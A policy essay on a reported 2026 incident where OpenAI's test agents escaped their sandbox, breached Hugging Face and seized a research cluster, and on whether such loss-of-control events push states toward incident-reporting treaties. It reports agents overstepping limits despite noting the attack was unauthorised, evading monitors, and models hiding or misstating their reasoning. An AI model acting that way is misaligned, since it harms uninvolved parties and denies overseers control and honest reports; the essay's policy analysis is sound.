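In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, and an agent is a program that carries out long tasks with little or no human help. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems on their own from start to finish.

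Over the next five months, OpenAI paused training twice, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, and Britain proposed an international compact. The breach is therefore the best real test so far of whether a loss of control can move states toward binding agreements, although some of these steps also had other causes.

### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Agents that got stuck found a way onto the internet, which their test environment should have prevented, and searched other companies' systems for the answers.

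| Date in July 2026 | Event | What Hugging Face knew about the source |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | Agents leave the test environment | Nothing |
| 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and contains them | An AI agent, owner unknown |
| 16 | Hugging Face reports the attack publicly | An AI agent, owner unknown |
| 19–20 | OpenAI discovers its agents' activity and contacts Hugging Face | OpenAI's models |
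| 21 | OpenAI publicly acknowledges responsibility | OpenAI's models |

Accounts differ slightly on the date of the escape. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) puts it at around 9 July, while OpenAI's timeline shows agents back on the internet on 8 July. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters article without naming them, but the timeline it published a month later agrees with the article on the main points.

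After 13 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research computing cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They had been outside their operators' limits for about eleven days, so this was loss of control. It was a mild form because OpenAI's staff had failed to notice the agents, rather than trying to switch them off and failing. The company began stopping the tests the same day a security alert led it to investigate.

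A sceptical official would find it hard to deny that AI caused the breach. OpenAI could read the agents' written reasoning, which showed that some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised but did it anyway, while others declined to take part. Many agents already had the correct answers and kept attacking because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade the test, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. Experts disagreed about whether to call the agents "rogue", but nobody seriously suggested that a person had directed the attack.

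### How much harm the agents did

The actual harm was small. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). The company found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, which developers around the world download and build into their own products. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

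In updates to its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it had found no other intrusion as serious as the one at Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that outside researchers later linked OpenAI's agents to activity on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and on a dormant German wiki. The activity on the wiki may have crossed a border, but a disused website would have given Germany little basis for demanding a treaty.

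The breach mattered more as a warning shot, a term OpenAI itself used. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. After the breach in July, a minister could no longer dismiss an AI system escaping and attacking strangers as a laboratory scenario, but could still argue about how much damage the next incident would do.

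### OpenAI's pauses and the reaction in Congress

OpenAI's own response has the best-documented link to the breach. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that OpenAI announced a two-week pause on 18 August in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Eight days later, OpenAI listed training delays among its responses to the incident and said its largest planned run was still on hold. It also cited the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a separate reason for stronger safeguards. The breach clearly contributed to the August pause, but OpenAI might have slowed down for Astra anyway.

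OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it explained that it had paused because a research model had gained limited internet access. This was a new incident, but the July breach probably made OpenAI quicker to react. Agents had reached the internet as early as May, and the company had not grasped how serious that was.

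Both pauses were voluntary, and neither bound OpenAI's competitors. A company that stops alone falls behind, which could give it a reason to support a rule for everyone. Match manufacturers had a similar worry about foreign rivals in 1906. Claims Journal reports that some leading American AI executives called for a slowdown after the breach. By December, they had not persuaded the US government to negotiate one.

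Members of Congress proposed new laws within days. One bill, the Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt AI models. Another, from six House members of both parties, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Given the timing, the breach very likely prompted the audit bill. A domestic response is also to be expected when both companies involved are American, because Congress could deal with them without asking another country.

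### Did the breach lead to the US–China channel?

The United States and China were already discussing AI before the agents escaped. On 14 May, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two countries' delegations were discussing it at a summit in Beijing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models.

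The plans for a formal dialogue also came too early to be a response to OpenAI's admission. Asia Times notes that Reuters first reported the planned talks on 21 July, the same day OpenAI acknowledged the breach, so officials had almost certainly begun planning before they knew that an American company's models were responsible. Each side presented the other as more eager for talks. Bessent said Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead in AI, while Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had called for talks because it feared losing its lead.

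The subject of the talks changed between May, when Bessent described a protocol against misuse by outsiders, and September, when the two governments were planning a channel for AI incidents, which could also cover a developer's own accident. As with the Moscow–Washington hotline, the terms fitted the failure that had just occurred. The evidence that the incident shaped the terms is weaker than it was for the hotline, because researchers had recommended emergency lines for AI for years, and rival powers often agree on such lines when they can agree on little else. Neither government appears to have named the breach as its reason. The breach did not start the talks, but it may have helped to put accidents on the agenda.

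### What the channel requires

The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September, and China's foreign ministry published its own account on 26 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says the agreement consists of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that China's one-page statement also mentioned a mechanism for AI incidents but gave few details.

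It is unclear which incidents the channel covers. Berkowitz says the White House did not explain how serious an incident would have to be, or what each government would tell the other. Almost two months later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A breach like the one in July might qualify, or each side might treat it as a private company's problem.

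Bessent said the United States and China should each be able to send the other a prompt warning of an AI accident, but nothing in the public statements requires them to do so. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement had no inspections, and each side judged for itself whether an incident qualified. The United States and China could accept a similar duty for AI without giving each other access to any model's weights.

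The talks also depend on the wider US-China relationship. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, and Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side. This gives the AI talks senior attention, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt them.

The two governments had scheduled a meeting of the dialogue for November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether their officials held a session of the dialogue that month. In September,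 Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants countries to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

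Burnham gave reasons for the compact other than the July breach. He warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human direction, and he cited a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack. His office's statement does not mention Hugging Face.

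The attack on the ministry cannot have started the plan either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported on 22 September that Burnham already intended to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a global AI agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. That was two months after OpenAI's disclosure, so the breach could have influenced him, but the timing doesn't establish that it did. The guardrail on quick reporting fits the July events well, but it would fit almost any AI incident.

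Burnham has not said that the compact would be binding. The G20 works by consensus, includes both the United States and China, and usually produces political declarations. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, so if the G20 talks stall, Britain could end up with neither the agreement nor the law.

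### Why loss of control could favour a treaty

Any country whose companies build frontier models could have the same kind of accident. Booth notes that Anthropic had disclosed an escape by one of its models in April. In China, a team linked to Alibaba had described an agent that mined cryptocurrency during training without being asked. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon. If so, neither the United States nor China could protect itself just by controlling its own laboratories.

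The absence of hostile intent also makes an agreement easier to reach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A government in OpenAI's position could admit to an accident without admitting to an attack. It was also hard to divide blame between the United States and China. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a Chinese open-source model helped defend against the American one.

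Governments would also give up less than under a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies and intelligence agencies want models that can hack, but they have no use for models that ignore their operators. A treaty could therefore require developers to isolate dangerous tests, monitor their agents and report escapes, without limiting how capable the models are. A limit on capability would be much harder to agree on, because it would also affect military plans and commercial competition.

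A Soviet satellite accident suggests that a shared danger and a lack of hostile intent are not enough by themselves to produce a binding agreement. Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, went out of control and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in January 1978. The Soviet Union had not meant to harm Canada, and nobody is thought to have died. A 1972 treaty already made states liable for damage from their space objects, and the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million in 1981. The UN General Assembly did not adopt principles for nuclear power in space until 1992, and its resolution was non-binding. The danger was real and had crossed a border, but the accident had done little damage and few countries operated such satellites.

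### Why this breach fell short

The Hugging Face breach put less pressure on governments than Cosmos 954 did. One American company's models had broken into another American company, which soon contained the attack and helped investigate it. American courts and regulators had jurisdiction over both companies. China had suffered no known loss, so it had little to demand from the United States, as was true of other governments after Three Mile Island.

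OpenAI also seemed able to fix the problem itself. It had run the tests without the safeguards used in its public products, and it later found that those safeguards reduced a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure in the same kind of test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A legislator could reasonably conclude that American companies should turn on the protections they already had, and that Congress could require them to. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the problem as fixable, but it also gave an unusually detailed account of its own failures alongside these figures.

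This conclusion may well be too optimistic. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that it was impossible to patch every route a creative AI system might find. In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, another research model gained internet access. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham in November that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems.

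If the institute is right, better test environments will help only for a while. After that, the leading developers might have to slow down together, which the United States could not bring about alone because Chinese companies would be free to continue. The July breach did not show that better test environments had stopped helping. Several escapes at careful American and Chinese laboratories would be stronger evidence, especially if those laboratories had used the safeguards that OpenAI left out.

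### The same breach at a Chinese hospital network

Suppose the agents had instead broken into the network of a group of Chinese hospitals. They would have had no obvious reason to look for test answers there, but they did use outside systems as staging posts and might have picked a poorly protected network as one. If they had disabled patient records, hospitals had postponed operations, and several patients had died, China would have suffered serious transboundary harm.

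The first danger would be the delay in identifying the source. Hugging Face had its first contact with OpenAI about the attack nine days after it began. During that time, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not who was running the agent. Delangue suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated (Stimson 2026, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). A Chinese investigator could make the same guess, but might also suspect an American intelligence agency with access to the same models. In April 2025, for example, police in Harbin blamed the US National Security Agency for cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games.

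The investigators could look for several signs of an accident.

| Evidence | What would suggest a runaway agent | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and volume | Thousands of actions, too fast for a person | States use AI agents too |
| What the intruder looked for | Answers to a test, with no interest in patients or officials | A spy could leave a false trail |
| Carelessness | Agents block one another's work or put stolen data in public | A badly run state operation could look similar |
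| Other victims | The same agents attack American companies that week | Different attackers can share tools |
| The developer's logs | A record of the task and each action | The logs belong to an American company |

Speed would be the least useful sign of whether a government ordered the attack, because the espionage campaign that used Claude was also too fast for a person. Evidence that AI carried out an attack doesn't show who ordered it. The other victims would be more informative, because an American agency would have little reason to break into an American company such as Hugging Face while attacking a hospital in China.

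The developer's logs would be the strongest evidence, if China could check them. Its investigators could keep the exact times and commands of the intrusion secret and ask OpenAI to supply them from its own records. A close match would show that the attack came from OpenAI's systems, but the investigators would also need to see the agents' original task and written reasoning to judge whether anyone had ordered it. American specialists such as the security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on the real incident, but Beijing would probably want its own experts, or some from a third country, to examine the evidence. OpenAI would have to let them see parts of its internal systems, which both the company and Washington would be reluctant to allow.

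The prospects for a treaty would depend on those first days. If Washington promptly established that the incident was an accident, admitted it and offered compensation, the case would resemble Chernobyl. States could then realistically agree to a binding duty to report escapes, and perhaps to minimum standards for testing dangerous models. If Washington denied any connection and OpenAI contradicted it a week later, Beijing might already have retaliated against the wrong party. Many in China would also suspect the company of covering for an intelligence agency.

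An incident channel could help most if China could use it to ask questions. Reuters' sources said OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had published its report, while OpenAI says it learned this from a security alert on 19 July. On either account, if Beijing had asked on 13 July for American laboratories to check their logs, they could have identified the source several days earlier. A treaty could require an answer within 48 hours. To comply, Washington would need the legal power to make its companies search their records, and the companies would need to keep good enough records for this to work.

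## Incidents that are hidden or reported late

Governments can respond to an incident only if they learn of it, and the pressure on them to act fades within weeks. Hugging Face published its account of the July 2026 breach before OpenAI had told anyone that its agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, other governments might have learned of it much later or not at all.

Hiding an accident can deny other governments the chance to demand stronger rules while the deaths are recent. In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors, so the deaths were evidence that it was cheating. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. American officials suspected the truth but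 could not prove it, and some American scientists found the meat story plausible. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role only in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then made a political commitment to mutual visits in a joint statement, but talks on a binding inspection system collapsed in 2001. Proof in 1979 might not have produced inspections either.

An incident can also cause less alarm when it is disclosed piecemeal. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that, within a few days that September, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including American government ones. Unlike the attack on Hugging Face, the Australian breach crossed a border and hit a government. It might have caused more alarm if a full account had come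 out in a week without other disclosures. But a series of disclosures can keep a subject in the news. According to Mills, the Hugging Face attack and the incidents that followed led top AI executives to ask for stronger international regulation.

### Why companies and governments keep quiet

A company that admits an accident invites lawsuits. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that within five weeks of OpenAI's admission, Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do and security reasons not to reveal weaknesses, Wilkinson and colleagues write. An honest account of an escape may reveal both the system's capabilities and the developer's security weaknesses.

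Share sales and takeovers give companies more reason to hide incidents. Hackers stole data on more than 500 million Yahoo accounts in 2014, and Yahoo's security staff knew of the theft within days. Investors learned of it only in September 2016, while Verizon was buying Yahoo's main business. Verizon later cut its price by $350 million, and American regulators fined Yahoo's successor $35 million for failing to disclose the theft. AI companies now face similar pressures, since Anthropic has listed its shares on Nasdaq. A listing also gives a company a reason to disclose incidents, because shareholders can sue over what it leaves out.

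Governments hide accidents to protect their prestige, as Moscow did at first after Chernobyl, or to protect military secrets. An army whose targeting software failed would be reluctant to explain how the software worked. A rival that finds out may stay silent too. The CIA learned within a few years that nuclear waste had exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in 1957 but did not tell the public.

Some incidents are reported late because nobody notices them at first. In May, OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the site. OpenAI missed the probing at the time, and Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a researcher in Germany, uncovered it in September, according to Claims Journal. Staff also misjudged some of the signs they did see. Sabin reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, nearly two weeks before the escape, and that the staff on call decided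 the test could continue.

A company can miss an incident because it chose not to look for one. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed executives to say the company was not monitoring its models properly during testing. According to the report, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. A law against concealment would not cover a company that didn't look for incidents, so it would also have to require monitoring and good records.

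### SARS and the duty to report disease

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. Chinese rules treated an outbreak of infectious disease as a state secret until the health ministry announced it, and officials feared damage to trade and the country's image. The ministry first gave figures to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel. WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003) traces hospital outbreaks in Hanoi, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto to contact in that hotel.

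During the SARS outbreak, China kept WHO's investigators out of Guangdong until April and understated the number of cases in Beijing. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, wrote that military hospitals were treating far more patients than the health ministry admitted, and Time published the claim on 8 April. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's total from 37 cases to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor. The outbreak killed 774 people worldwide before it ended that summer.

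The International Health Regulations then in force did not require China to report SARS. They covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and governments often failed to report even those, according to ASIL's *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*. WHO also could not use information from unofficial sources. Its members had asked for a revision in 1995, but a 1998 draft won little support and progress was slow.

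Work on revising the International Health Regulations moved quickly after SARS. In May 2003 WHO's members passed a resolution that, according to WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules*, put the revision "on a strong footing". The members approved the new regulations on 23 May 2005, as CIDRAP's *WHO updates rules to prevent spread of disease* (2005) reports, and the regulations took effect on 15 June 2007. They did not have to wait for ratifications because they bind every WHO member that does not opt out in time.

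A government must now notify WHO of any event that may constitute an international public health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, as WHO's *International Health Regulations enter into force* explains. A few diseases, including SARS, are always notifiable. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
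- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to two of the questions must report the event. WHO may also consider reports from doctors, journalists and others, and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

SARS mainly influenced when the reform happened and what governments would accept. Experts had identified the main faults of the old rules before 2003, and avian influenza also influenced the new ones. But governments had shown little enthusiasm for a similar reform in 1998, and the new clauses addressed the failure to report that SARS had exposed. This is good evidence that exposed concealment can itself lead to a binding rule.

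It helped that hospitals abroad could recognise the disease without China's cooperation, as Sweden had detected Soviet fallout. It also helped that China had publicly punished its own officials, because it could then support the reform as a correction already under way. China made no comparable admission about its early handling of COVID-19.

### How well governments have kept the duty

A government that reports a disease outbreak may lose trade or travel that it would have kept by staying silent. After Mexico and the United States reported a new strain of influenza in April 2009, some countries banned their pork, although people did not catch the disease from eating it. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other governments began stopping flights from southern Africa within days. Governments are supposed to avoid unnecessary restrictions under the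 International Health Regulations, but nobody can force them to comply.

COVID-19 was the hardest test of the International Health Regulations. WHO learned of the first cluster on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission, not from a formal notification. It asked China for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the regulations allow for a first reply. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm human-to-human spread until 20 January. Tanzania stopped publishing its COVID-19 figures in the spring of 2020.

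The regulations contain no penalty for any of this. They also count the 24-hour reporting deadline from the end of an assessment, so a local official can postpone the duty to report by delaying the assessment. Even so, WHO heard of COVID-19 within weeks of the first known cases, whereas it had waited about three months for figures on SARS. The internet explains part of that improvement, but only the new rules allowed WHO to act on what it found online.

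### What AI companies must report

AI companies' reporting duties come from domestic and EU law. The strictest numerical thresholds for reporting are in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. According to Booth, both cover only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

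California's law is a little broader. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, it also covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. It also applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident without a numerical threshold. The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds reporting deadlines.

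Suppose that a company's agents escape and do $900 million of damage to other companies' property, but nobody is hurt.

| Rule | Main threshold | Deadline | Would the company have to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; any injury if control is lost | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, unless the clause on deception applies |
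| New York, RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU, AI Act | "Serious" harm, with no figure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Very probably |

The damage from the July breach was far below both American thresholds. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, but that the governor signed a weaker one after industry lobbying. A high threshold spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but it also excludes most near-misses, which could warn governments before anyone dies.

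Even under EU law, it was disputed whether OpenAI had to report the breach. OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that even this breach was reportable. One difficulty is that the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, while a research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of the hacking.

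OpenAI did not file reports on the RubyGems activity or on its agents' use of the German wiki as a message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* infers that the company may read "serious incident" narrowly. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims of attempted hacking. By October the AI Office was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

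Who receives a report matters as much as the threshold for reporting. California may pass reports to its own legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. Chinese network operators must report major cybersecurity incidents to Chinese authorities within hours. An American company's report to the AI Office does cross a border, but it comes from the company, not its government, and it does not go to China.

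### Models that stay inside the companies

Many people could witness an accident involving a public chatbot, but one involving an unreleased model may have only a few witnesses, all of whom work for the developer. After the July breach, an anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while" and that models had broken out of test environments before. The day before OpenAI acknowledged the breach, it revealed that it had shut down another internal model for the same reason. Sabin reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

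AI companies may now keep more of their strongest models out of public view. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates and said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Staff were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

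Keeping a model internal reduces misuse by outsiders, but it also prevents users, customers and independent researchers from noticing failures. The developer's own staff could miss them too because, according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it.

California law addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to periodically send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It also protects some employees who report dangers. Such employees could expose a hidden AI incident, as Jiang did with SARS, but they would have to be willing to risk their careers, and governments would need some way to check their claims.

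### Proposals for international reporting

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has drawn up a common format for describing AI incidents, and the European Commission wants its own rules to fit it. The format would make national reports comparable, but it doesn't require anyone to send them to other countries. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that developers expand trusted arrangements for sharing information with governments, and that experts in different countries build private channels before a crisis. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact and the US–China channel could help, but so far neither creates a legal duty to report.

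Proposals also differ on what reporting is for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that their goals and design choices sometimes conflict. A system meant to punish companies needs names and proof, while one meant to help them learn works better if people can report mistakes without fear. NASA has run a confidential learning system for American aviation since 1976, which gives pilots limited protection from penalties. The European Commission has taken a small step in that direction by stating that an AI incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

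A treaty modelled on the health regulations would go further by requiring governments to report certain accidents to an international body, which could also ask about accidents it had heard about from other sources. The threshold for reporting could be based on questions about the accident instead of a count of deaths. The July breach was plainly unusual, and agents loose on the open internet could easily have caused damage abroad. Those two answers would have been enough to require a report under the health regulations' test, although nobody was hurt.

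### Objections to a duty to report

A detailed incident report could help other attackers. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and anyone who read about it before it was fixed could have used it too. Security researchers already handle this problem by telling the maker first and publishing later. An international duty to report could work the same way. The first notice could give only the time of the incident, the networks affected and whether the developer had regained control, and the technical account could follow after repairs. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, because spies would have reason to target any office that collected the reports.

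Over-reporting is a more practical difficulty. Mills's September article describes investigations into tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, most of which had caused no known harm. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of deliberately difficult tests. If a company ran those tests 300,000 times and had to report each attempt, it would send 4,500 reports. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, and investigators could not look closely at most of them. Governments could avoid this overload by asking companies to report only totals for behaviour that stays inside a test, and to file an individual report whenever a model reaches somebody else's system or staff cannot promptly stop it.

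The hardest objection to answer is that rivals could exploit the reports. If Beijing were notified that an unreleased model had found an unknown flaw, it would learn that the model existed and roughly what it could do. China and the United States also each have reason to suspect that the other would exploit what it learned. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft concluded a year later that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers to use more such flaws. The United States has kept flaws secret for its own spies to use, as the WannaCry attack revealed. A rival could also use an honest report as grounds for banning a company's products, as governments used South Africa's report to stop flights.

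American officials could also object that the duty would burden the United States more than China. Journalists, courts and outside researchers would expose an American company that kept quiet, while a Chinese laboratory would face less scrutiny at home. That is true of accidents inside a closed network, but once agents reach the public internet, foreigners can find traces of their activity, as Wiedermann-Moeller did from Bielefeld. A right like WHO's to demand an answer based on unofficial evidence would apply to Chinese agents as well as American ones.

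## A mass-casualty terrorist attack planned with AI

No company or government could hide a terrorist attack that killed hundreds of people, although it might take months to learn whether AI had helped the attackers. No mass-casualty attack planned with AI is known to have happened by December 2026, so any forecast of how states would respond has to be inferred from other events. Four are especially useful because governments already had a proposal or treaty text when each one happened, and the results differed.

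| Event | What governments already had | What they did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | A treaty on terrorist financing that four states had ratified | Adopted a binding Security Council resolution in 17 days |
| Exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling, 2003–04 | An American proposal for a resolution | Adopted a binding resolution in April 2004 |
| Sarin attack in Tokyo, 1995 | A signed treaty on chemical weapons, not yet in force | Ratified it faster in Japan, with no new treaty |
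| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | A draft inspection protocol that Washington had just rejected | Left the protocol dead |

### Two attacks on the United States in 2001

Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. On 28 September the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. The meeting lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The resolution obliges every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and help other states' investigations. It also set up a committee to monitor compliance and called on states to report to it within 90 days.

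This is the clearest trigger of the four. Governments had adopted a treaty against terrorist financing in 1999, but most had not yet ratified it when the September 11 attacks happened. The UN Security Council then imposed many of the same duties on all states at once. Few governments had objected to the duties themselves, so the attacks overcame delay more than opposition.

When the anthrax letters killed five people in autumn 2001, the United States had already rejected a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that July. Parties to the convention had negotiated for six years over the protocol, which would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. According to Tucker's *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)*, the United States objected that the protocol would not catch cheats and would burden American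 biotechnology companies and biodefence programmes.

By the time the parties met in November, weeks after the letters, the American position had hardened. In *US Statement to the Fifth BWC Review Conference*, Bolton (2001) conceded that nobody yet knew who had sent the letters, but argued that the protocol would not stop groups like al-Qaeda. The United States proposed national measures instead, such as criminal penalties for possessing biological weapons and tighter control of dangerous microbes. On the last day it demanded an end to the protocol group's mandate, and the chairman suspended the conference for a year. *Waiting for Godot or Saving The Show?* (Chevrier, 2002) reports that the parties reached only a modest agreement when they resumed.

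Bolton had a point, because terrorists do not declare their laboratories. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory had sent the letters, and visits to declared sites would probably not have caught a single employee either. The existing draft was designed to detect cheating by states, not attacks by individuals. The letters therefore gave Washington a reason to control people who handle pathogens, but no new reason to open its own laboratories to inspectors.

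### The Khan network and the Tokyo subway

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He confessed on television in February 2004, and on 28 April the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, summarise the resolution's three main duties. States must not help private actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, must outlaw such activity at home, and must control the weapons and related materials in their territory.

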